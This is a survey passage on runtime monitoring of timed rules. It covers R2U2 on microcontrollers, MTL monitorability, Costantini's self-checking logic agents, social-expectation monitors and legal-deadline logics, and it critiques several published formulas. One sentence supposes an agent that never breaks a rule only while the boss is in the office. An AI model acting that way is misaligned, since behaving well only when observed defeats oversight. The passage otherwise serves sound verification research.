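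For "since", R2U2 stores three numbers besides the queue: the last step at which the right-hand side was true, the last step for which it has given a verdict, and the next step it needs from its inputs. "Once" is a special case of "since". In O[0,10] *low*, the first number is the time of the last low reading, and H[0,10] *high* is the negation of this formula. R2U2 therefore uses the timestamp method, and a longer window needs no more numbers. When a window ends before the present, R2U2 computes the answer as soon as the window closes and queues it with the later time it applies to. The answer to H[5,15] *high* for minute 20 enters the queue at minute 15.

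R2U2 queues results because two parts of a formula can finish at different times, and the earlier result has to wait for the later one. It calculates the size of each part's queue in advance. It takes the longest time that any sibling (another part feeding the same operator) can need to produce a result, subtracts the shortest time the part itself can need, and adds one slot. Every queue has at least one slot.

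In the future version of the heart-rate rule, a low reading can settle the trigger immediately, while the part about the call can take twelve minutes to settle. The trigger's queue therefore needs 12 − 0 + 1 = 13 slots. The call part takes at least ten minutes and the trigger at most ten, so the call part's queue needs one slot.

With a 24-hour window and one reading a minute, the same calculation gives 1,443 slots for the trigger, so a fixed amount of memory can still be large. The past-only form of the rule, O[2,2] H[0,10] high → O[0,2] call, avoids this growth because results wait only for the two-minute deadline, not for the whole window. However, it needs the extra clause about missing history.

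### Immediate and delayed verdicts

A rule about a past window ending now can be checked immediately because all its readings have arrived, but a rule with a deadline may have to wait for later readings. To handle this delay, the original 2014 design of R2U2 used two observers for each formula. The synchronous observer outputs "true", "false" or "maybe" at every step. The asynchronous observer outputs only final verdicts, and the intervals in the formula determine how long each verdict can take.

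At minute 13, the agent hasn't called yet, so the synchronous observer reports "maybe" and the asynchronous one reports nothing. If the agent still hasn't called at minute 15, the asynchronous observer reports (false, 13). A control program that reads this output must use the time in the pair, because the verdict is about minute 13 but arrives at minute 15.

R2U2 often reaches a final verdict before the limit. Suppose that in the future version of the rule the rate is high from minute 3 through minute 8 and low at minute 9. Every window that starts from minute 3 through minute 9 contains the low reading, so none creates an obligation. R2U2 can settle all seven windows at minute 9 with the single entry (true, 9).

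Aurandt and colleagues also removed an unnecessary delay from "until". The older code for p U[a,b] q waited for results from both p and q. But whatever p is, the formula is true if q is true at the start of the window and false if q is false throughout it. The new code gives a verdict in these cases without waiting for p.

### Performance on small hardware

Aurandt and colleagues tested R2U2 on 22 rules for the electrical power system of CySat-I, a small satellite, and 16 rules for the aerobraking control of the Nova Somnium sounding rocket. Both sets of rules came from earlier projects. They ran the tests on a 48 MHz microcontroller with 48 KB of working memory and no operating system. Storing a day of one-second readings for four conditions would have filled most of that memory.

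The average time was 5.4 ms for the satellite's rules and 2.5 ms for the rocket's, or roughly 7,000 to 12,000 clock cycles per rule. Progression on the helicopter's computer took at least 42,000 cycles per formula and step. The rules and processors differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that R2U2 needs little computation even for a monitor built for small computers.

The group also compared its new version, written in the programming language Rust, with the previous one in C. On a desktop processor, the new version was 1.5 to 10.5 times as fast, depending on the set of rules, and its queues used a third to two thirds as much memory. Much of the gain came from giving more operators their own instruction. "Or", for instance, used to take four instructions because R2U2 built it from "and" and "not". Past operators did not save time by themselves, since a set of 35 random past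 formulas took 8.0 ms on the microcontroller, compared with 5.6 ms for 35 random future formulas.

These tests measured speed and memory use rather than the ability to catch faults. In use, R2U2 has detected a timing fault in a flight plan on a traffic-management system for unmanned aircraft. On the Robonaut2 robot, it ran in spare space on the knee's control chip to distinguish between possible causes of a fault.

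Aurandt and colleagues also found faults in R2U2 while working on the new version. When they wrote proofs for its operators by hand, they discovered that a queue with one slot always appeared empty to the part that read it. The previous version had hidden this problem by giving every queue two extra slots. Verus, a program-checking tool, then found places where arithmetic on sensor values could exceed the largest number the computer can store and wrap around to a wrong one.

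An 8-bit counter without a cap would have the same flaw in the heart-rate rule. After 255 high readings in a row, the next high reading would reset the counter to zero and cancel the trigger while the patient was still in danger. The new R2U2 stops counting at the largest number it can store and sets a warning flag. Verus could not check some of the code, including the parts that use decimal numbers, and it did not cover the compiler, so the group also relied on extensive testing.

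### Which timed rules a monitor can decide

Some rules cannot be decided from a log, no matter how much memory the monitor has. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) studies which timed rules avoid this problem. Its results cover infinite traces of timestamped events in which time eventually passes every bound, so they do not apply to a sensor that goes silent for ever.

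A rule is violation-monitorable if some monitor never gives a wrong verdict and reports every violation after finitely many events. It is satisfaction-monitorable if some monitor never gives a wrong verdict and reports every satisfaction after finitely many events. Under this definition, a rule is monitorable if it meets at least one of these conditions.

For MTL with future operators, a simple test is provably sufficient to show that a rule is monitorable. The first step is to write every temporal operator as an "until", so that F p becomes *true* U p and G p becomes ¬(*true* U ¬p). The second is to ignore every "until" that has a bounded interval or only expresses "next". If every remaining "until", however deeply nested, is under an odd number of negations, the rule is violation-monitorable. If every one is under an even number, the rule is satisfaction-monitorable. If none remain, it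 is both.

The heart-rate rule in its future form, with G in front, has only one unbounded operator, the G itself. The "until" in G's definition is under one negation, so a monitor can report every violation. If the rule applies only to obligations that start within a 12-hour shift, G becomes G[0,720] and nothing unbounded remains. A monitor can then also confirm that the agent complied, at minute 732 at the latest. No finite log can settle the rule without its deadline. That version fails the test because it also contains an unbounded F under an even number of negations.

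A deadline somewhere in the rule is not enough. An example with the same structure as one of theirs is

G( call → F[2,5] ( nurse ∧ F call ) )

A nurse must come two to five minutes after every call, and the agent must call again at some point after that. If no nurse comes, a monitor can report the violation after five minutes. If the nurse comes on time but the agent never calls again, the agent has broken the rule, though no finite log can prove it.

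Whether this rule is monitorable depends on the definition. Pnueli and Zaks's older definition requires only that a verdict always remains possible. The rule meets the timed version that Grosen and colleagues published in 2025, because after any log the agent might call and get no nurse. The stricter definition is more useful to someone who wants to treat a clean log as evidence, because the looser one allows violations that no monitor will ever report.

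An MTL rule that fails the test may still be monitorable, because Amara and colleagues do not claim to have found every monitorable rule in MTL. They also define a more expressive logic, which can also state rules such as "every second event is a call". They prove that every formula in this logic that is monitorable by the general kind of monitor they define is equivalent to one that passes a similar test on its form.

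They also correct an error in their earlier work that matters to anyone who rewrites timed rules by hand. They had used a standard LTL equivalence to replace a negated "until", but it fails when the "until" has an interval. In MTL, p U[1,2] q is false if p is false at time 0, even if q becomes true within the interval. The LTL equivalence misses this case because p fails before the interval begins.

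Checking a monitorable rule may still require unlimited memory. Amara and colleagues note that a monitor can check a response within a deadline in fixed memory if the interval includes zero, but not in general. With F[0,2] call, one call answers every open trigger. With F[1,2] call, it answers only triggers that are at least a minute old, so the monitor has to store the times of the newer ones. The number of stored times can grow without limit if any number of triggers can occur within a minute. R2U2 avoids this because it works in fixed time steps, which limit the number of triggers in any interval.

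## Logic-programmed agents that check themselves at intervals

Stefania Costantini, of the University of L'Aquila, puts the checks inside the agent, whereas R2U2 is a separate program that reads every sample. At set intervals, the agent suspends its work, tests a timed rule about its own state and runs a repair if the rule fails. The rules use A-ILTL (Agent-Oriented Interval LTL), a version of LTL with time intervals. *Self-checking Logical Agents* (Costantini 2021) defines the logic in full, and *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini 2024) gives a shorter definition and more examples. The 2021 text was a workshop paper in 2012, and the 2024 text appeared in a journal in 2022.

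The agents run in DALI, an extension of the programming language Prolog. A Prolog program consists of facts and if-then rules, and it runs by trying to prove a goal from them. DALI adds events and actions. Whenever an agent reacts to an event or performs an action, it stores a time-stamped record called a past event. A rule that mentions a past event refers to the most recent record of it.

### The office-temperature rule

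An A-ILTL rule has the form OP(m,n;k), followed by a condition and a repair. OP is an operator such as ALWAYS, EVENTUALLY or NEVER. The interval runs from m to n, and k sets how often the agent checks. One of Costantini's examples keeps an office between 19 and 21 degrees during working hours:

ALWAYS(8:00, 17:00; 10 min) 19 ≤ temperature ≤ 21 ÷ modify_temperature(S)

The repair comes after the sign ÷. Every ten minutes, the agent reads the temperature. If it is out of range, the agent adjusts it using whichever energy source S (grid electricity, gas or solar panels) is cheapest at that moment.

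Costantini describes the rule as sometimes failing and sometimes succeeding within the same day. If the room is at 18.6 degrees at 9:10 and back at 19.3 by 9:20, the rule fails at the first check and succeeds at the second. Under the stricter 2021 definition, ALWAYS succeeds at a check only if the condition has held at every state since the interval began. After the cold reading at 9:10, the rule would fail at every check until 17:00, and the agent would keep adjusting a comfortable room. Judging each reading separately makes more sense for a thermostat, but it doesn't show whether the condition held all day.

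A rule can also have an "improvement" action, which runs if the rule succeeds. In an example from the 2021 text, someone must lose five kilograms between 15 May and 10 June. They go on a stricter diet if they miss the date and return to a normal one if they succeed.

### Rules that start from an event

Some conditions apply only after a particular event, and other events can cancel them. *Self-checking Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2013), a two-page summary of the earlier work, gives the example of a car that should run properly for six months after a check-up. This should hold even if the car is driven on long trips, but not if it has an accident. If the car breaks down without an accident, the owner asks for a free repair under the guarantee. After an accident, the owner contacts the insurance company.

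The 2024 text applies the same scheme to a battery-powered robot.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Preceding event | The robot recharged its battery at time T |
| Condition | The charge stays above "low" from T to T + 6 hours |
| Expected events | Normal work, such as cleaning or delivering packages |
| Cancelling events | Unusually heavy work, such as drying a flooded floor |
| Immediate reaction to a low charge | Stop the robot |
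| Repair after a violation | Warn the user of a possible fault |
| Repair after a cancellation | Go and recharge |

The robot needs the list of cancelling events to choose the right repair. A low battery suggests a fault in the battery or charging station if it follows normal work, but not if it follows a flood.

The two texts differ on when a rule counts as cancelled. The 2021 definition requires that a cancelling event has occurred and that the condition has failed, while the 2024 definition requires only the event. Under the newer wording, a robot that dries a floor and still has plenty of charge should recharge anyway, although the accompanying explanation mentions recharging only when the battery is low.

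It is also easy to write such a rule backwards. Costantini wants the robot to recharge once six hours have passed since the last time, and the 2024 text prints this as

ALWAYS (more than six hours since the last recharge) ÷ recharge

A repair runs when its rule fails, so as printed, this rule sends the robot to recharge only during the first six hours. The operator should be NEVER. A rule with higher stakes has the same error. It should make an agent drop any goal that its designer did not specify or its user did not approve, but as printed, it makes the agent drop the acceptable goals.

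### Fixed bounds and sliding windows

In the heart-rate rule, F[0,2] call covers the two minutes after whichever point the program is evaluating. A-ILTL's bounds are fixed. In the 2024 text, EVENTUALLY(m,n) p is true if p is true at some state from number m to number n, whatever the current state is. EVENTUALLY(0,2) call therefore refers to the first three states of the trace even after the agent has been running for a week. Fixed bounds suit an interval such as 8:00 to 17:00, but not "the last ten minutes", which has a different beginning and end at every check.

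The 2021 text treats operators with two bounds in the same way. It also has two operators that count from the current state. NEXT(m) p requires p in the state m steps ahead, and EVENTUALLY(m) p requires p at some point between now and then. ALWAYS(m) p instead requires p from a fixed state onward.

An author can still make a window slide. The 2021 text allows variables as bounds and lets a rule include a "context", which gives the variables their values before each check. The operator NOW supplies the current time. "High throughout the last ten minutes" then becomes

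ALWAYS(T0, T; 1 min) high :: NOW(T), T0 = T − 10 min

The context comes after the double colon, and the agent recomputes both bounds every minute. To evaluate the condition, it needs the earlier readings as well as the current one, but its set of current past events holds only the latest record of each event. A simpler solution is to record every low reading as a past event and use R2U2's timestamp method, which the programmer has to set up by hand.

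A deadline that starts from an event doesn't need a sliding window. In the 2021 text, an agent manages a cash machine in a small room. If a customer enters at time T, the rule EVENTUALLY(T, T + 5 min; 30 s) requires the customer to have left within five minutes, and the agent checks this every 30 seconds. If the rule is violated, the repair is to alert a human operator.

But T is the time of the *latest* entry. If one customer enters at 12:00 and another at 12:04, the limit moves from 12:05 to 12:09. If the second leaves at 12:06, the rule is satisfied even if the first has collapsed. The heart-rate monitor avoided this problem by storing the oldest unanswered trigger. A DALI agent can keep older records if its designer configures it to, but this rule would also have to distinguish between customers.

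The formal definition also doesn't fix how much clock time passes between checks. The agent checks every k-th state, and a new state begins only when something happens that affects the agent, so ten states could take a second or a whole night. The examples use minutes and hours instead, and the 2021 text converts the clock times of an interval's bounds into nearby states. Costantini lists the explicit treatment of real time and deadlines as unsolved.

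### What the ban on nesting rules out

The 2024 text does not allow one temporal operator inside another, but the 2021 text allows an interval operator inside an ordinary LTL operator. A rule in the 2021 version can therefore require that *every* order received on day d leads to a delivery within k days.

Costantini accepts this limit to avoid representing intervals and their interactions in the logic. The agent then only has to test a simple condition from time to time and needs no program for temporal reasoning. The checking time, excluding repairs, grows in proportion to the number of rules.

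However, many rules from the earlier cases have no direct equivalent in A-ILTL. One is the helicopter's rule for picking up a box, F[0,5000] G[0,1000] attached(uav, box), because its one-second interval starts at a moment that the rule does not fix in advance. A programmer could add code that records when the box became attached. The rule could then require that, within six seconds, there is an attachment that began in the first five seconds and has lasted for one. This works, but it puts part of the requirement in ordinary program code, where a reader of the rule cannot see it.

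### What periodic checks miss

An agent that checks every ten minutes can miss any breach shorter than ten minutes. If the office is too cold for four minutes, the agent detects it only if a check falls within those four minutes. If the breach is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance of detecting it is 4/10.

| Length of the breach | Chance that a ten-minute check sees it |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10% |
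| 4 minutes | 40% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 10 minutes or more | 100% |

If five four-minute breaches started at independent times, the agent would miss all five about 8% of the time. It can miss regular breaches much more often. For example, if a delivery door lets in cold air from 8:03 to 8:07 every morning, checks at 8:00 and 8:10 will never detect it.

Sampling can also cause false alarms. Suppose a rule requires a room to reach 21 degrees at some point in the morning, and the room stays that warm for only four minutes. An agent that checks every ten minutes will miss this 60% of the time and then run an unnecessary repair. The cash machine avoids the problem because its rule tests for a stored record of the customer's exit, which is still there at the next check.

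Costantini acknowledges that a breach can come and go between checks and offers two remedies, one of which is to check more often. Catching every four-minute breach requires a check at least every four minutes, or two and a half times as many checks as before. Since each check interrupts the agent's work, Costantini advises designers to have few rules and choose their frequencies carefully. Costantini and Tsintza (2012), in *Temporal Meta-Axioms in Logical Agents*, add that anyone who introduces more rules or more frequent checks must test whether the interpreter can keep up.

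The other remedy is a safety margin. Suppose a water tank must never fall below 100 litres and the agent can draw at most three litres a minute. The level can drop by 30 litres between ten-minute checks, so the rule should use a limit of 130. If the level is at least 130 at one check, it will be at least 100 at the next, when the agent can stop drawing water if necessary. The agent will sometimes stop while the tank still holds an acceptable amount. Costantini also gives a milder repair, which allows only small withdrawals once the level is close to the limit. A margin depends on knowing how fast the quantity can change, and it does not work for yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a door is locked.

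Checking before each action is safer than checking periodically when the agent itself would cause the breach. The cash machine's agent checks every eight-hour supply of money only periodically, but its withdrawal code always compares the requested sum with the money in the machine. The 2024 text has general rules of this type, called *solve* and *solve_not*. The agent can perform an action only if any *solve* rule for it succeeds and no *solve_not* rule does. These rules run whenever the agent attempts the action, so it cannot perform a forbidden action between periodic checks.

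### Self-checking or a separate monitor

Costantini's main argument for self-checking is that agents change. An agent that learns may adopt goals and plans that its designer did not foresee, and in an open system, other agents can join or leave at any time. Nobody can examine all the possible situations before deployment, so some checks must happen while the agent runs.

This argument supports monitoring in general, but a check inside the agent can use information that an outside observer may not have. One of Costantini's rules makes an agent retry a goal it hasn't achieved if the goal still seems possible and its time has not run out. A monitor that records only actions could not distinguish an agent that had given up from one that was following a longer plan. A self-checking agent can also repair itself by changing its goals or replacing part of its program.

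The same access makes the checks less independent. If the interpreter gets stuck in an endless calculation, the checks stop too. The agent's rules rely on its own records, in which an event "happens" when the agent perceives it, at the time given by the agent's clock. A faulty sensor can therefore cause the same errors in the agent's behavior and in its checks. In DALI, the programmer also has to write the code that records goals. If the agent pursues a goal without recording it, a rule about unapproved goals won't detect it.

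A separate monitor with its own clock and sensors would avoid most of these problems, but it would have to rely on the agent's reports for information about its goals. The two methods can be combined. On the ward, the agent could check that it still has the goal of calling for help, while a separate monitor reads the heart rate and places the call if the agent does not. Costantini recommends combining run-time checks with verification before deployment, but does not test how well self-checking works when the agent is faulty.

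### The queue experiment

In the published experiment, Costantini compared the speed of two versions of an agent that manages a queue of requests. The same request must never be in the queue twice, so that no customer can get extra turns by asking repeatedly. One version was almost entirely in Prolog and kept the queue as a list. The other used DALI's past events to remember which requests had arrived. Each test, run on a Microsoft Surface Pro 7 laptop with 16 GB of memory, put up to 500 random numbers in the queue and then removed them.

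Costantini reports the times as charts. With few requests, the Prolog and DALI versions took about the same time, with Prolog slightly faster. DALI became faster as the number of requests grew. Costantini and Tsintza had described the same experiment, with the same pattern of results, in 2012. Costantini concludes that A-ILTL rules are practical to run and even improve efficiency.

The experiment does not support that conclusion well. It did not vary how often the agent checks, because this would have been hard to reproduce in Prolog. The printed DALI program does not contain the A-ILTL rule. Instead, an ordinary line of code checks for a duplicate before the program adds each number, so the experiment compares two ways of storing a queue.

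The two programs may not have done the same amount of work. Both draw from about 300 possible numbers, and neither removes any until it has finished adding. The Prolog version skips a repeated number but still counts the attempt, so it can finish a test of 500. The printed DALI version counts only numbers that are not yet in the queue, so it cannot complete a test of more than about 300. Unless the program that ran differed from the printed one, the DALI times for the largest tests do not come from completed runs.

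Costantini also mentions encouraging results from agents that manage energy use in buildings, but gives no figures. Neither test measures how many breaches the periodic checks catch.

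## Social and legal duties: what happens after a deadline is missed

Costantini's agents check rules about themselves, but many duties are owed by one party to another. Suppose a customer must pay an invoice within 30 days. If the customer doesn't pay in time, F[0,30] pay becomes false and a monitor has nothing left to check, but the seller still wants the money and perhaps a late fee. Temporal logic can detect the missed deadline, but researchers disagree about whether it can also express what the customer owes afterwards.

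### Promises between independent agents

An electronic institution is an explicit set of rules for a system that anyone's software agents can join, such as an online market. Nobody can inspect every participant's code, so someone has to check the agents' behaviour while the system runs. Cranefield proposed a language for such rules in the 2005 paper *A rule language for modelling and monitoring social expectations in multi-agent systems*.

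The language has future and past versions of "next" and "until", and the two versions of "until" are used to define future and past versions of "eventually" and "always". Each "until" has an interval of real time, whose bounds can be relative to the present ("+3 hours") or fixed dates. An interval can also stand alone as a formula, which is true whenever the current time is within the interval. The binder ↓ stores the current time in a variable and can round it down; for example, ↓week w sets w to the start of the current week.

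In Cranefield's example, an agent sells weekly market reports for an annual fee. It makes an offer at time t, and the customer has one week to pay. After payment, the agent must send a report every week for 52 weeks unless the customer cancels. With shortened names and the past operator O from earlier, the rule is

G( paid ∧ [t, t+1 week) → ↓week w. ( (¬O[w,now] sent(w) → F(now, w+1 week) sent(w)) W[now, w+52 weeks] cancelled ) )

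| Part of the rule | Intended meaning |
|---|---|
| paid ∧ [t, t+1 week) | The customer has just paid, less than a week after the offer |
| ↓week w | Let w be the start of this week |
| ¬O[w,now] sent(w) → F(now, w+1 week) sent(w) | If this week's report has not gone out yet, it will before the week ends |
| W[now, w+52 weeks] cancelled | This applies until the customer cancels, or for the full 52 weeks if the customer never does |

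W is "weak until", which differs from U in that the event on its right need not happen.

The printed rule doesn't quite match this intention. The variable w gets its value only once, when the customer pays. In week 5, the formula therefore still refers to the report for week 1, and a provider who sends that one report complies for the whole year. Adding a second binder inside the weekly condition fixes this by setting a new variable to the start of whichever week the program is evaluating.

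When the left-hand side of a rule matches the current state and the history, the monitor adds the right-hand side to its list of expectations. It then updates the list by progression, as on the Linköping helicopter, except that it subtracts the actual time since the last state because events arrive irregularly. It reports each expectation as fulfilled or violated once the outcome is certain.

A new state begins only when the agent acts or observes something it considers significant. Even the repaired rule therefore fails to detect a missing report in a week without events, unless a clock signal counts as an event. Cranefield treats the sending time in a message's header as the time of the act and leaves forged or inaccurate times to a separate mechanism. The Prolog prototype worked on a fixed database of states and was not connected to an agent.

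### Rules about fulfilment and violation

The 2005 monitor reports a violation to its user, but a rule has no direct way to mention one. Suppose a library lends books for 14 days and fines late borrowers, with one state a day. A rule for the fine has to describe the breach again from scratch:

G( O[14,14] borrowed ∧ ¬O[0,14] returned → F[0,7] fine )

This is manageable for one deadline. For the 52 weekly reports, the condition would have to restate the whole schedule, and anyone who changed the schedule would have to change the condition too.

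*Modelling and Monitoring Interdependent Expectations* (Cranefield, Winikoff and Vasconcelos, 2011) solves this with three operators. Each takes a rule's condition and the expectation it creates.

| Formula | True at a point when |
|---|---|
| Exp(borrowed, F[0,14] returned) | the rule has created an expectation that is active at this point |
| Fulf(borrowed, F[0,14] returned) | the trace up to this point settles that active expectation as true |
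| Viol(borrowed, F[0,14] returned) | the trace up to this point settles it as false |

The rule for the fine now has Viol(borrowed, F[0,14] returned) as its condition and F[0,7] fine as its expectation. An earlier version of the logic did not allow one of these operators inside another. Cranefield and colleagues show that this restriction was unnecessary, because whether formulas using any of all three operators are true depends only on the present and the past. A program can therefore always evaluate them in time to trigger another rule.

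Other uses of temporal logic rules include ending a probationary period once an agent has passed a test and making resources available as soon as a duty arises. An agent could also adopt a policy of never breaking a certain rule while the boss is in the office.

If the borrower keeps the book, Viol is true on day 14 and false on day 15, because the definition carries an expectation forward only while its outcome is undecided. The fine therefore arises once, without the extra clause that the heart-rate rule needed to avoid repeated calls. However, the expectation that the borrower will return the book also ends on day 14. A library that wants the book returned as well as the fine paid has to include both in the second rule.

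### What someone does and what someone owes

The formula F[0,14] returned is true if the borrower returns the book within 14 days, even if the borrower had no duty to return it. Whether the borrower *owes* the book on day 10 is a separate fact, and it does not depend on whether the book comes back on day 12 or never.

*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) keeps two records for each step of a business process, one of what is true after the step and one of the obligations in force. A breach is a particular kind of mismatch between the two. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) makes a similar separation in a logic of actions. For example, an agent that unlocks a door acquires a duty to get it locked again, and the duty lasts until something explicitly ends it.

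With a separate record of duties, it is possible to distinguish several kinds. Governatori illustrates them with Australian rules:

- An *achievement* obligation requires an act at least once while the obligation is in force. A telephone company must acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days.
- A *maintenance* obligation requires a condition to hold throughout. The company must not take credit action over a disputed amount while it is investigating the complaint. Many prohibitions have this form.
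- A *punctual* obligation applies at a single step. The company must acknowledge a complaint made by phone immediately.
- A *preemptive* obligation can be met before it comes into force. People who move cash across the border in certain ways must report it before the movement takes place.
- A *perdurant* obligation survives its own breach. A company that misses the two-day limit must still acknowledge the complaint.

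The heart-rate rule creates a non-preemptive achievement obligation, so a call at minute 12 didn't count. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) uses a logic with one operator for maintenance obligations and four for achievement obligations, one for each combination of preemptive or non-preemptive and perdurant or non-perdurant.

Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, had already objected that an "until" formula identifies a missed deadline but doesn't specify what happens next. In their examples, missed deadlines have quite different consequences.

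| Duty | Breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pay within 30 days of receiving the invoice | No payment in time | The customer still owes the payment, and also a fine |
| Deliver a wedding cake before the party | No cake by the party | The baker no longer owes the cake, and the couple may not have to pay |
| Keep a bank balance positive for 30 days | Any day without a positive balance | The bank blocks the account |

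Defeasible logic, in which a conclusion stands unless another rule defeats it, can express rules for missed deadlines. For example, an invoice due by day 30 needs four rules. The first creates a duty to pay with no end date, and the second ends that duty on the day after payment. The third records a breach if the duty still exists on day 31, and the fourth creates a duty to pay a fine if there is a breach.

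If an invoice arrives on day 0 and the customer pays on day 20, the duty ends on day 21 and there is no breach. If the customer never pays, the program derives a breach on day 31, and from then on the customer owes both the original sum and the fine. The deadline only determines when a breach occurs, and the duty to pay continues past it. For the cake, the first rule instead ends the duty at the wedding.

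A fine or other penalty can compensate for a breach. In the 2014 scheme, a process is still compliant if it has compensated for every breach. The compensation is itself an obligation, so someone can breach it and then compensate for that breach too. Governatori also gives a stricter version, in which compensating for a missed compensation does not compensate for the original breach.

### Governatori's case against temporal logic

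Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that linear temporal logic may be unsuitable for legal norms. The argument uses a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Someone who collects it illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

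The act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. A company without a court order collects both at point 1 of the trace, and at point 2 it destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the illegal collection of personal information but does not make that collection permitted. Because the company was never allowed to collect personal information, section 3 prohibited it from collecting medical information, and nothing excuses that violation. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

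To translate the act into LTL, Governatori needs formulas for prohibition and permission. A prohibition on collecting personal information becomes G ¬personal, meaning that the information is never collected. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, usually treats a permission as the absence of a prohibition. The absence of G ¬personal is ¬G ¬personal, which is equivalent to F personal, so permission to collect the information becomes a statement that it will be collected at some point.

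Governatori also introduces an operator, ⊗, for duties whose breach a later action can compensate for. The formula ¬personal ⊗ destroyed is true if nobody ever collects personal information, or if somebody collects it and it is destroyed at the same point or later. The translated act consists of four formulas, all of which are true of the company's trace.

| Formula | Intended meaning | Why it is true at point 1 |
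|---|---|---|
| ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroyed) | Without an order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it | The company destroys it at point 2 |
| order → F personal | With an order, you may collect personal information | There is no order |
| G ¬personal → G ¬medical | If you may not collect personal information, you may not collect medical information | The company does collect personal information |
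| F personal → F medical | If you may collect personal information, you may collect medical information | The company collects both |

The formulas are also true at every other point, so a checker would find the company compliant. The third formula fails to rule out the illegal act. It should apply because the company had no permission to collect personal information. In the translation, however, breaking the ban on personal information lifts the ban on medical information.

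*No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) makes the same kind of argument against tools that use temporal logic to check business processes, again with an example where LTL and the legal reading of the norms give different results.

### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, accept the legal verdict and agree that the four formulas get it wrong. They reject the step from "permitted" to "will eventually happen", since the two have completely different meanings. In their view, the example shows only that this is a bad translation. They classify traces directly instead:

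| Class | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G( order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical) ) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G(¬order ∧ personal → F destroyed) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical) |
| Violating | F( ¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed)) ) |

Every trace belongs to exactly one class. The company collected medical information without an order, so its trace is violating. If it had collected only personal information and then destroyed it, the trace would have been weakly compliant. The classification therefore records that a breach took place, which a single formula such as "do not collect, or else destroy" would not.

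Governatori had anticipated part of this reply. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, he concedes that the example defeats one formalisation, not LTL itself, and that someone could work out which traces are lawful and construct formulas to fit them. He calls this useless, because people would have to do the legal reasoning first, and checking the formulas against the traces they came from would always succeed. He also defends F as the natural choice for permission. If it is unacceptable, he argues, LTL cannot express permissions, which the law needs to determine which duties are in force.

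Alechina and colleagues' formulas classify traces by what the act requires, so the objection that the check would always succeed doesn't apply to them. The check can fail on a new company's log. But people did have to do the legal reasoning first. Section 3 of the act refers to a *permission*, while the formulas refer to a court order, because somebody worked out that an order is the only source of permission.

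Suppose parliament decides that a person's consent also permits the collection of personal information. Only section 1 of the act would change, but every "order" in the formulas would have to become "order or consent". An author could avoid this by using a basic statement, *may_collect*, throughout. LTL would then handle the permission easily, but something outside the formula would have to determine when *may_collect* is true.

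So Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL can separate lawful traces from unlawful ones, which is what a monitor needs. Governatori's argument is stronger against the idea that one can translate a statute clause by clause, exceptions included, by replacing "must" with G and "may" with F. In the abstract of a later talk, on ACSW's *Professor Guido Governatori* page, he still makes the broader claim that temporal logic either fails to capture some aspects of legal reasoning or conflicts with the expected legal outcomes.

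The reply's formulas would also need to change before anyone could check them against a growing log. "Eventually destroyed" has no deadline, so the log could never show a violation, as with the heart-rate rule without its two-minute limit. Alechina and colleagues note that a real rule would have a time limit. They also suggest ¬read U destroyed, which is closer to the wording of section 2 and becomes false as soon as somebody reads the data before it is destroyed.

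### Deadlines in data-usage policies

GUCON is a system for data-usage policies, which govern what people must or must not do with data once they have access to it. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) adds start times and deadlines to GUCON's obligations. The system stores facts and time-stamped events in a database and uses a query to find the cases to which each rule applies. It then compares the start time, the deadline and the time of the act, if there was one, without using temporal operators.

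Akaichi and colleagues take their examples from an imaginary hospital. A doctor must sign a patient's diagnostic report within 12 hours of discharge. The patient must sign a discharge form before the scheduled end of the stay, so this duty has a deadline but no start time. The doctor must also share a treatment plan after the laboratory results are ready. This duty has a start time but no deadline, and they point out that it can therefore never be violated.

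An obligation can have more than one status at once. It is *active* between its start and its deadline, and *expired* after the deadline. It is *fulfilled* if the act took place in time. If the act has not taken place, the obligation is *not satisfied* before the deadline and *violated* afterwards. In the worked example, the patient leaves at 10:30 on 20 July and the doctor signs at 12:30. When the program runs the next morning, it classifies the obligation as fulfilled and expired.

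Suppose the doctor signs at 23:00 instead, half an hour late. Under the paper's definitions, an obligation is violated only if the database contains no record of the act. The obligation is therefore violated at 22:45, but the late signature at 23:00 removes the violation. The obligation is then expired, not fulfilled, and the database counts as compliant again. The paper's algorithm instead treats an act after the deadline as a violation. None of the ten published test cases includes a late act, so the tests could not reveal the conflict.

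The printed algorithm also wrongly checks for fulfilment only when the current time is before the obligation starts, so it could never report that the doctor signed on time. The program that produced the worked example must therefore differ from the printed one.

The algorithm's treatment of lateness is better for an audit, because a deadline has little force if a late act erases the breach. But neither version treats the doctor as still obliged to sign at 22:45. Akaichi and colleagues define an expired obligation as one that is no longer enforceable, which suits an obligation to deliver a wedding cake but not one to sign a medical report. A perdurant obligation would record the breach at 22:30 and remain in force until the doctor signed.

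Akaichi and colleagues measured the program's speed on synthetic records for 100 patients, with up to 21 rules and databases of up to a million entries. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rules and to the size of the database. The program writes each obligation's status to a separate report, but the rules' conditions refer to the database. A hospital that wanted a missed signature to trigger a further duty, such as informing the head of department, would therefore have to load the report back into the database or describe the breach again in the new rule's condition.

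## German motorway law: safe distance after another car cuts in

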